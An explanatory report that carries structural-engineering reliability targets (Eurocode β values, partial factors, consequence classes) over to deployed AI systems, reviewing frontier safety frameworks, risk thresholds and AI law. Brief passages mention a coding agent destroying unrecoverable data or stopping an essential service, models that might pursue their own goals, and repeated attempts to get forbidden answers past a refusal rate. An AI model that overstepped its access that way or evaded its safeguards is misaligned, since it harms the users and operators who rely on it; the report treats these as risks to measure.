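# How acceptable failure probabilities could be calibrated for deployed AI systems

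## What a target failure probability is

A target failure probability is the highest probability of failure that a code or regulator accepts for a class of systems. The idea comes from structural engineering. Nobody knows the strongest wind of the next fifty years or the exact strength of every piece of steel, so no engineer can promise that a bridge or an office block will stand. Code writers therefore decide how small the chance of failure has to be, and write design rules meant to keep it that small. In Europe those rules are the Eurocodes, ten standards for buildings and civil engineering works. The first, EN 1990, sets a target failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years for an ordinary building.

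Developers and regulators of AI systems face the same kind of question. A hospital assistant or a general-purpose chatbot will sometimes fail. More testing and safeguards will usually make it fail less often, and somebody has to decide when the failures are rare enough. Whether the structural method can help depends on its details, and a single beam can show most of those details.

### One beam

To assign a probability to failure, engineers first define a limit state, the condition beyond which a structure counts as having failed. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of EN 1990, separates ultimate limit states, which concern collapse and similar structural failure, from serviceability limit states, which concern problems such as a floor that sags too far. For lasting serviceability damage to an ordinary building, the EN 1990 target is about 7 in 100 over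 50 years, nearly a thousand times the target for collapse. Vrouwenvelder (2014) points out in *Reliability based structural design* that some systems pass gradually from a desired state to an undesired one, so the sharp boundary is partly a convenience.

One example is a 6 m beam that rests on a support at each end and carries its own weight along its length and one heavy load in the middle. The numbers come from *Calibration* (Köhler, 2020), a set of lecture notes on how writers of structural codes choose safety factors. S is the bending moment that the loads cause at the middle of the beam, and R is the bending moment that the beam can resist, both in kilonewton-metres (kNm). The beam fails if R − S is below 0, and the failure probability, Pf, is the probability of that.

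Both quantities are uncertain. The permanent load contributes 9 kNm on average, with a standard deviation of 1.35. The variable load, taken as the largest in any one year, contributes 15 kNm with a standard deviation of 6. So S has a mean of 24 and a variance of 1.35² + 6², or 37.8. The beam's resistance R has a mean of 60.1 and a standard deviation of 6.0, which makes its variance 36.1. If all of these follow normal distributions (bell curves) and vary independently, then R − S is normal too, and the two variances add. The reliability index β is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margin:

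β = (mean R − mean S) / √(variance R + variance S) = (60.1 − 24) / √(36.1 + 37.8) = 4.2

In words, the average margin lies 4.2 standard deviations above the point of failure. To turn that into a probability, engineers use Φ, the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations:

Pf = Φ(−β) = Φ(−4.2) ≈ 0.000013

That is about 1 in 75,000, and because the variable load was a yearly maximum, it is 1 in 75,000 per year.

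Most real problems include variables that are not normally distributed, so engineers calculate Pf by other means and then solve the equation for β. *Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, defines β as −Φ⁻¹(Pf). Every failure probability therefore has a corresponding β, and a higher β always means a lower probability of failure.

| β | Pf | About one in |
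|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |
| 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,000 |
| 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 |
| 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 770,000 |
| 5.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000,000 |

The scale is easy to misread because a small increase corresponds to a large drop in failure probability. Going from 3.8 to 4.7 cuts the probability by a factor of more than fifty.

The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curves in their tails, where there is little data. Engineers often describe yearly maxima of wind or snow with a Gumbel distribution, which gives extreme values more weight than a bell curve does. If a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation replaces the normal one for the beam's variable load, Pf rises from about 1 in 75,000 to about 1 in 1,700, even though the beam is the same. Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, makes the general point that a calculated reliability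 is conditional on the knowledge used to calculate it.

### Partial factors

Most engineers never calculate Pf. They take loads and strengths from the code, multiply the loads and divide the strengths by different numbers, called partial factors, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. The Eurocodes recommend factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the structure, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as wind, snow and the people inside. Each material also has its own factor, such as 1.5 for the compressive strength of concrete.

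The values that engineers multiply and divide, called characteristic values, are already cautious. In Köhler's example, the beam's material has an average strength of 200 megapascals (MPa), but the check starts from 167 MPa, which 95 samples in 100 would exceed. The variable load averages 10 kilonewtons (kN), but the check starts from 16.6 kN, which the load stays below in 95 years out of 100.

To get from a target to factors, a code writer looks for the likeliest way for the beam to fail. With a target of β = 4.2, each variable sits away from its mean by α × β standard deviations, where α is that variable's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the whole margin. Here α is about 0.70 for the strength, 0.70 for the variable load and 0.16 for the self-weight. The likeliest failure therefore combines a strength of 141 MPa, a variable load of 21.7 kN and a self-weight 10% above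 average. Each partial factor is the ratio between this value and the characteristic one:

- strength: 167 / 141 = 1.18
- variable load: 21.7 / 16.6 = 1.31
- permanent load: 1.10, since its characteristic value is the average

An engineer can use these three factors to get the same beam as the full calculation, with β = 4.2, and doesn't have to work with probability distributions.

Köhler shows that a second set of factors, 1.05 on strength, 1.34 on permanent load and 1.44 on variable load, leads to the same cross-section for this beam. But in a 20 m beam under the same loads, self-weight makes up two-thirds of the average load instead of three-eighths, and the first set gives a β of about 4.0 while the second gives about 4.2. Code writers cannot give new factors for every span, so they search for one set that keeps β close to the target across a range of designs. This search is called calibration.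 Köhler does it by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between β and the target, and gets 1.08, 1.38 and 1.35, with a remaining sum of 0.026. A single overall safety factor, the older practice, leaves a sum of 1.88. More factors allow a more even level of safety but make the code more complicated.

The Eurocodes also fix α at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for the main load, because calculating it properly requires the reliability analysis that partial factors are meant to spare the engineer. Both values are deliberately a little too large. In the simple case of one strength and one load, a design meant to reach β = 3.8 can end up as high as 4.04.

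*Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), a report from the European Commission's research centre (JRC), finds that the actual factors, 1.35 and 1.50, on average meet the target of β = 3.8 over 50 years with sufficient accuracy. Formichi (2025), chair of the committee responsible for EN 1990, quotes this finding in the slides *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) puts the average at 3.74. The committees took most of the factors from long building experience, so the textbook order, in which the target comes first and the factors follow, is somewhat idealized.

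### The chain from risk to rules

Partial factors are the bottom of a chain that ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, divides into numbered levels.

| Level | What the designer starts from | What the designer works out | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, risk-based | costs and consequences | the design with the best balance of cost and risk | exceptional structures; setting targets |
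| 3 and 2, reliability-based | a target Pf or β | a design whose calculated Pf meets the target | unusual uncertainties; calibrating codes |
| 1, partial-factor | factors and characteristic values | a design that passes a fixed check | everyday design |

At Levels 3 and 2, the designer no longer has to put a value on the losses from a collapse, because the target already includes that judgement. At Level 1, the designer uses partial factors and no longer works with probabilities either. Köhler's *Target Reliability II* states that designing to a target gives the same answer as weighing the full risk only if the target equals the failure probability of the best design. For the levels to agree, the partial factors must also produce designs with that failure probability, although the designer never calculates it.

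The condition can hold only approximately for a whole class of buildings. Köhler describes the code writer's position as a game against chance. The code writer picks a β before chance determines the structure it will apply to. A designer then sizes that structure to meet the β, and chance determines the real loads and strengths. A good target therefore works well overall across the structures that might be built, though it will be somewhat wrong for nearly every one of them.

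A reliability calculation contains no explicit description of consequences, so it provides no way to distinguish a failure that stops at one column from one that brings down the whole building. The new edition of EN 1990 addresses this with a separate robustness requirement, under which an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. Formichi's slides illustrate the requirement with Ronan Point, the London tower block.

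The target depends on the consequences of failure, the period it covers, and the cost of further safety. A failure that could kill many people calls for a lower probability, so a concert hall has a stricter target than a greenhouse. Risk accumulates over time, so β = 4.7 over one year and β = 3.8 over 50 years are roughly equivalent targets for a building when each year's loads are independent of the last. JCSS's *Target Reliability* allows a higher failure probability where further safety is expensive relative to the structure.

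According to NIST, the US standards institute, the writers of structural codes must decide how safe is safe enough on behalf of society as a whole. In Europe, Formichi notes, national authorities are responsible for the target, and β = 3.8 is only a central reference value.

### When the targets became explicit

People built safe structures long before building codes had formal reliability targets. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, reports that codes had no such targets before about 1970, that researchers worked out the numbers between 1970 and 1985, and that targets entered the codes after that. The Dutch researcher Ligtenberg made an early proposal in 1971, followed by a Nordic committee in 1978 and the German standards body in 1981. Also in 1981, König and Hosser in Germany proposed target reliability indices of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for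 50 years, which EN 1990 still uses for ordinary buildings.

In the United States, *Probability Based Load Criteria* (Ellingwood, MacGregor and colleagues, 1982) used constrained optimisation to compute load factors for common construction materials. This method is a more elaborate version of the search that Köhler carries out on one beam.

EN 1990 appeared in 2002, and a second generation of the Eurocodes is now replacing the first. According to BSI, the first-generation documents remain the applicable standards in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028, unless an authority or a project's specification requires otherwise. The second generation keeps the partial factor method as the default, so a structural engineer can still spend a career applying partial factors of 1.35 and 1.50 without calculating a failure probability.

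### The same chain for AI

In this report, a deployed AI system is an AI model together with the software, instructions and safeguards around it, in use outside its developer's own tests. Examples include a public chatbot and a hospital assistant that drafts notes for doctors. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Many deployed systems can use the same frontier model, so a fault in the model could show up in all of them at once.

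For deployed AI systems, the top of the chain would be an accepted probability of a defined harm, such as a hospital's AI assistant writing a fatal drug dose into a patient's record without anyone catching it. The next level would be a target for the whole class of hospital assistants. The bottom level would be rules that a developer can follow without estimating the probability, such as a pass mark on a fixed test or a requirement that a pharmacist approve every prescription. Some developers already have bottom-level rules called capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they must add safeguards or stop.

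Köhler could derive a factor of 1.31 from β = 4.2 because the example gave a mean and a standard deviation for every load and strength, and a formula for when a load exceeds a strength. An AI developer would need equivalents of those statistics and that formula, as well as reason to believe that systems which pass the rule fail no more often than the agreed limit.

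## How acceptable risk is set for AI systems today

AI developers and regulators already use thresholds to decide when a system needs more safeguards. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, capability thresholds on what the model can do, and risk thresholds on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these three types and proposes a use for each.

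| Threshold | Example | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁵ operations in training | picking out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | a model can help a novice make a biological weapon | triggering further safeguards |
| Risk | a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour | the ideal test, once estimates are reliable |

Training compute is a rough proxy for risk, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. It is also easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

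A model's abilities are a better guide to its risk. A model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins, and its developer can test for that ability before release. But the danger also depends on factors that such a test doesn't measure, including how many terrorists there are, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from US aviation, where it applies to failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limits such as allowing the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage to rise by no more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y.

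Developers do not always use these names. In 2023, OpenAI called its own limits "risk thresholds", although they described what a model could do.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

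A risk model links an AI model's abilities to a risk threshold by tracing the steps from something the model can do to the harm that might follow. A company sets the threshold and builds a risk model for, say, a biological attack. It then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

To find a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model that estimates how many groups will attempt an attack, how well the safeguards work, and how test results translate into real chances of success. Suppose that the company will accept an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly probability of a successful attack, and that two groups attempt one each year. The AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. If safeguards have a 90% chance of denying a group any help, the model could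 raise that chance by up to 1 in 2,000 without safeguards and still stay within the limit once they are in place. The capability threshold is the test result at which a model would add that much.

The paper gives five reasons for setting risk thresholds. The main one is that a risk threshold concerns harm to the public, whereas a capability threshold may cover an ability that turns out to do no harm. Second, if a company measures every risk in expected deaths or dollars, it can put the same limit on cyberattacks as on biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen one by one may allow far more risk in one area than in another. The paper acknowledges that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison. Third, a threshold ties an estimate to a decision, so a company can't produce an alarming estimate and then ignore it. Fourth, the company chooses the limit in advance, so it can't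 look at the estimate first and then call that level acceptable. Finally, a limit on harm can outlast a list of required safeguards because companies may meet it by whatever methods work best at the time, although regulators would need a lot of expertise to check that they had met it.

Koessler and colleagues also answer four objections. The one they take most seriously is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They reply that researchers should improve the methods and collect data on near misses, and that until then a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that crosses a threshold might have to notify its board or run more tests.

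Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to foresee or answer for. The paper's reply is that criminal and tort law face the same problem, since causing a harm is not enough for liability under either. Regulators would have to define which effects count, and might include attacks by malicious users but leave out job losses.

Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. The paper suggests checks by regulators, the use of outside assessors, and having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack. This reply is weaker than the others, because a company that divides up the estimate still chooses the risk model that combines the results.

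The last objection is that people disagree about how much a life is worth or how cautious to be when little is known. The reply is that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

The paper describes three ways to set a number for acceptable risk. Regulators can base it on the risks people already accept in ordinary life, such as driving. They can copy another industry's number, as most seem to have done. Or they can weigh costs against benefits, which few have tried systematically.

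Risk limits from other industries are hard to copy for AI because they vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly probability of anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A limit also depends on which hazards it covers. US rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the overall level about the same.

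Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Their main precedent is the maritime industry, whose regulators calculated the ratio of aviation's benefits to the deaths it causes, using company revenue to measure benefits, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

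### A design rule without a target

A risk threshold for an AI system corresponds to the target failure probability in structural engineering, and a capability threshold corresponds to the partial factors derived from it. A developer who tests whether a model can help a novice make a weapon does not calculate a probability, and neither does an engineer who applies partial factors.

A safety rule can be set before anyone chooses a target failure probability, as most of the Eurocode factors were. Engineers can still work backwards from those factors to a reliability index because they have statistics for loads and strengths. A capability threshold also has no stated target, and the failure probability it implies can't be calculated without a quantitative risk model.

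Such a rule still allows some risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that states no limit defines acceptable risk implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders then have trouble examining the choice.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once had something close to a safety factor. Its early policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a tested model would be far enough below a capability threshold to allow considerable further scaling. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. Without a target probability and statistics like those for the beam, Anthropic could not calculate whether a factor of six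 was too high or too low.

### Numbers in developers' frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other means. The resulting documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, rely mostly on capabilities.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its most precise threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress reached double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration was likely. Doubling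 means two years of progress in one, so if effective scale (computing power combined with efficiency) grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a doubled year.

These numbers measure ability, cost and speed, while the policy's standards for harm are qualitative. For weapons that a novice could make with a model's help, a developer should argue convincingly that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic does not quantify "significantly".

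Capability thresholds have also been harder to apply than the argument for them implies. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, in April and July, and describes it in its changelog as "difficult to operationalize". Testing for an ability may still be more reliable than estimating harm, but the advantage shrinks when the ability is as broad as doing a research team's job.

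The February rewrite of the policy also changed what Anthropic promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

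Instead of setting a fixed limit, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic said these reports would "quantify risk", but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) describe likelihood with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". A reader would need a range of numbers for each phrase to compare those claims with a target failure probability.

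OpenAI's main document is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 for new legal requirements in California and the EU, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. One of its capability thresholds is numerical, though. A model crosses it if AI development achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

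Stelling and colleagues also examined the 2025 frameworks of xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and has no equivalent for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind refers to numbered security levels from the research organisation RAND, which describe how well a company protects a model from theft. Its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", a phrase it does not define. It explicitly declines to set criteria for acceptable risk from models that might pursue their own goals. Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and commits to stopping development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of them and safeguards fail.

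| Developer and date of framework | Number, or nearest equivalent | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | human research staff replaced at a cost within a factor of 5; double the rate of progress | ability, cost and speed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | one model generation in a fifth of the time; thousands of deaths or grave injuries | speed; severity |
| xAI, 2025 | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | severity |
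| Google DeepMind, 2025 | RAND security levels | protection against theft |
| Meta, 2025 | outcomes described in words | type of harm |

xAI has also set a limit on its model's answer rate, the share of forbidden questions in a test that the model answers. This looks more like a failure probability than anything in the table, but it is not a probability of harm. The result depends on which questions the testers chose. It also leaves out how many people ask such questions, how often they try again, and whether an answer would help them do damage. Suppose that a model answers 5% of forbidden questions. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Yet if most of those answers are useless to an attacker, the chance of harm could be tiny. The same 5% is compatible with both.

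### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

In their 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

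Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Meta's framework scored highest on risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept, with 22%. OpenAI followed with 16% and xAI with 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%. Companies have been fairly willing to name the disasters they want to prevent, but they have not stated how small the chance of one has to be. Meta earned 75% for describing in words the harms it would not tolerate, and OpenAI and xAI earned at least 50%. No company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability, and almost none earned anything for seeking outside guidance or public input on the limit.

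Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. A capability threshold can therefore allow more risk over the years even if nobody changes it.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had promised to share them. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. Because the criteria come from older industries, a low score shows that a company is far from those industries' practice, not that its models are dangerous. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third, and Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework before the February 2026 rewrite.

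### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the language of structural safety. It covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. Developers must manage the risks so that the remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, so a company could try to satisfy it with either a target failure probability or a reasoned expert opinion. The Act's risk categories don't provide a number either. Koessler and colleagues observe that lawmakers did not define them by likelihood and severity. The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 9 applicable from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025.

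The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If a model poses systemic risk, the measures against that risk must take its "severity and probability" into account. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code asks each company to set its own risk acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of capability, and makes risk estimates optional. While national authorities in Europe are responsible for the target reliability of buildings, the developer first sets the acceptable level of risk for the most capable AI models, even though Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers.

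California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also builds on the companies' own documents. Large developers must publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law's definition of catastrophic risk gives numerical thresholds for deaths and damage but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so developers have no probability limit to violate unless their own frameworks set one.

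Proposals for federal legislation have concentrated on controls other than a ceiling on the probability of harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small".

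## Consequence classes and the grading of failures

Structural codes sort structures into consequence classes by how much harm a failure would cause, and set a reliability target for each class. Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* describes the sorting as a rough assessment of the harm from each kind of failure, usually in lives and in economic or environmental losses.

### Classes for buildings

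The first edition of EN 1990 has three consequence classes. *Economically Optimum Structural Design* (Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora) lists the targets and some typical structures.

| Class | Consequences of failure | Typical structures | β over 50 years | Pf over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | agricultural buildings | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | medium | homes and offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
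| 3 | high | bridges, public buildings | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

Each step up in consequence class cuts the accepted failure probability by a factor of seven or eight, but it changes the engineer's calculation only slightly. One load table in the Danish rules for applying EN 1990, Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2023), multiplies loads by an extra factor of 1.1 in class 3 and 1.0 in the other two classes.

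The 2023 revision, whose latest British edition is BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), adds a lowest class, CC0, and a highest class, CC4. According to Formichi, designers may use the Eurocodes or other rules for CC0. The revision also has a category for parts such as partitions, ceilings and cladding, whose failure has the least serious consequences. So a single building can contain parts at different consequence levels.

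Assigning buildings to classes is harder than the table suggests. The Eurocodes became mandatory in Denmark in 2009, but Danish Standards' *Consequences classes for building structures* (2021) reported that designers and building officials were still unsure which class some structures belonged in.

The US design standard ASCE 7-22, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, sorts structures into four Risk Categories. Engineering Express' *ASCE 7 Risk Category Summary* gives storage sheds as an example of Category I, most homes and businesses of II, schools and gathering places of III, and hospitals and emergency utilities of IV. The category also affects which hazards engineers must consider. According to ENR's *ASCE Adds 500-Year Flood Protection to 7-22 Design Standard*, flood loads for everything above Category I must now be based on a flood with a 1-in-500 chance of occurring each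 year. The new tornado rules apply only to Categories III and IV.

For an ordinary Category II building that would fail gradually, the target is β = 3.0 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 per year. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that at this rate, no more than about one of perhaps 10,000 American communities should see a failure from too much snow every three years.

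### Failure with and without warning

An overloaded steel beam usually bends a long way before it breaks, so people may notice the sag and leave. Engineers call this ductile failure, as opposed to brittle failure, in which a part snaps without warning. JCSS recommends higher reliability for any part that would collapse suddenly, because nobody would have time to limit the harm.

Under ASCE 7-22, the way an ordinary building would fail can affect its target failure probability more than its category does. In Category II, which covers ordinary buildings, the yearly target is 3 in 100,000 if failure would be gradual and the damage local. The target falls to 5 in a million if the failure would be sudden or widespread, and to 7 in 10 million if it would be both, a fortyfold difference overall. Moving a building with gradual, local failure from Category II to Category IV tightens the target only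 about sixfold, judging by the index that Holicky and colleagues quote for Category IV from an earlier edition.

According to Danish Standards, Denmark's current guide assigns a consequence class without considering whether a structure would give warning before it fails. Under the revised EN 1990, those who choose a reliability level should consider how the structure could fail, the consequences, the public's aversion to the failure, and the expense of preventing it.

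Targets are also hard to compare unless they refer to the same limit state. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* gives two yearly probabilities from ASCE 7-22. The first, 1.25 in 100,000, is for the failure of any single member of a Category III building under loads other than earthquakes, where the damage does not spread widely. The second, about 20 in 100,000, is for the collapse of a building in an earthquake. The accepted probability is about sixteen times higher for the worse event. Cost may be part of the reason, since JCSS advises a lower reliability where loads are as uncertain as those in earthquakes and further safety would be prohibitively expensive.

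### Measuring consequences with ρ

Words like "medium" and "high" leave room for argument. The JCSS model code ties its classes to a ratio, ρ:

ρ = (construction cost + direct cost of failure) / construction cost

If a building costs €10 million and its collapse would cause another €20 million in losses, ρ is 3.

| ρ | Consequences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | minor | farm buildings, silos, masts |
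| 2 to 5 | moderate | offices, factories, apartment buildings |
| 5 to 10 | large | main bridges, theatres, hospitals, high-rise buildings |

JCSS combines these classes with the cost of further safety in a table of targets, which stops at ρ = 10. If ρ is higher and the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, the committee calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

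Holicky and colleagues calculated ρ for the roof of an open stadium with 4,000 places, where the main danger is heavy snow. The roof costs €1 million. They assumed that a collapse would bring down 10–25% of it, and counted €250,000 for demolition and €200,000 to €400,000 for six months of lost business. They also assumed that during a winter event, 200 to 500 people would be under the falling section and 1–5% of them would die. But events fill the stadium for only about three hours every two weeks in winter, and the roof is no more likely to collapse during an event than at other times. They therefore estimated between 0.03 and 1.7 expected deaths per collapse. At €2 million per death, doubled to include injuries, the failure costs between €570,000 and €7.5 million in total.

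So ρ is between 1.6 and 8.5, a range that includes values in all three classes, and it could reach 29 if the whole roof collapsed. Holicky and colleagues find that the economically best β over 50 years rises from 3.3 to 3.7 across the range they used for a partial collapse, and to 4.0 for a total one. A β of 3.3 is a failure probability of about 1 in 2,000 and a β of 4.0 is about 1 in 32,000, so the uncertainty about consequences changes the target failure probability by a factor of about fifteen. They conclude that this uncertainty hardly matters because β changes so little, but that understates the difference in failure probability.

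The low death toll depends on the assumption that snow and crowds are independent. Holicky and colleagues note that this assumption would not hold for a dance hall, which is more likely to fail when it is full. It would also be a poor assumption for deliberate misuse of an AI system, because an attacker can choose when to attack to do the most damage.

### Equal probabilities and unequal failures

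Neither a consequence class nor Pf measures how badly a particular design fails once it passes the limit. *Beyond the Design Point*, by Broccardo and Royset, gives an example with one strength and two possible loads, tuned to give the same failure probability of 2.45 in 10,000. One load has a heavier tail, so when it exceeds the strength, it tends to do so by more.

They also propose reporting a "buffered" failure probability. To find it, an engineer widens the failure region to include near misses until the average outcome inside the region equals the limit. Worse failures lower the average, so the region must include more near misses, which raises its probability. In the example, the buffered probability is about 7.0 in 10,000 for the design with the heavier tail and 6.7 in 10,000 for the other. This ranks the designs, but a 5% difference would hardly change what anyone builds.

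The gap is much larger in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (Leblouba, Barakat and Awad, 2025), which simulates two designs a million times each. Both have a failure probability of almost exactly 1%, but one is subject to a rare extreme load in addition to the ordinary ones. That design has a slightly better β (2.335 against 2.327), but when it fails, the load exceeds the strength by about twice as much on average (2.08 against 1.01).

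They convert this average shortfall into a new index, the β of a system with a normally distributed margin and the same average shortfall. The new scale is harder to use than the ordinary β scale. Even the milder design scores only about 0.2, which would normally mean a failure probability of 42%. The harsher design has no score because its average shortfall is larger than any the scale covers. Leblouba and colleagues treat the missing score as a useful warning sign and intend the index to supplement β.

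If code writers adopted either idea, a design would have to meet a limit on the depth of failure as well as its target probability. The objection seems right, but the depth of a failure doesn't measure its harm. A slightly overloaded column in a crowded theatre can kill more people than a badly overloaded one in an empty barn, so codes would still need the consequence class.

The distinction carries over easily to some AI systems. Suppose two AI hospital assistants each write the wrong drug dose once in 10,000 prescriptions. When they err, one is typically off by 10% and the other by a factor of ten. They have the same failure probability, but a hospital should not regard them as equally safe.

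### Limit states for AI systems

Placing an AI system in a consequence class requires first defining what counts as a failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, identifies this as a basic difficulty. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail.

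One can still write limit states for particular uses. A triage assistant is software that ranks patients by how urgently they need care, and a coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own. A coding agent with "production access" can change the live systems that customers depend on. The table uses the EN 1990 distinction between ultimate and serviceability limit states, and follows JCSS in treating a failure as a serviceability matter only if it doesn't threaten life or limb. For the coding agent, major losses also count as ultimate failures.

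| System | Possible ultimate limit state | Possible serviceability limit state |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | a user follows dangerous advice and suffers lasting injury | the answer is wrong, and the user notices or loses only time |
| Hospital triage assistant | a patient waits longer than is safe because of a wrong ranking | staff have to correct a ranking before it delays anyone |
| Coding agent with production access | the agent destroys data that nobody can restore, or stops an essential service | the agent makes a faulty change, and automated tests reject it |

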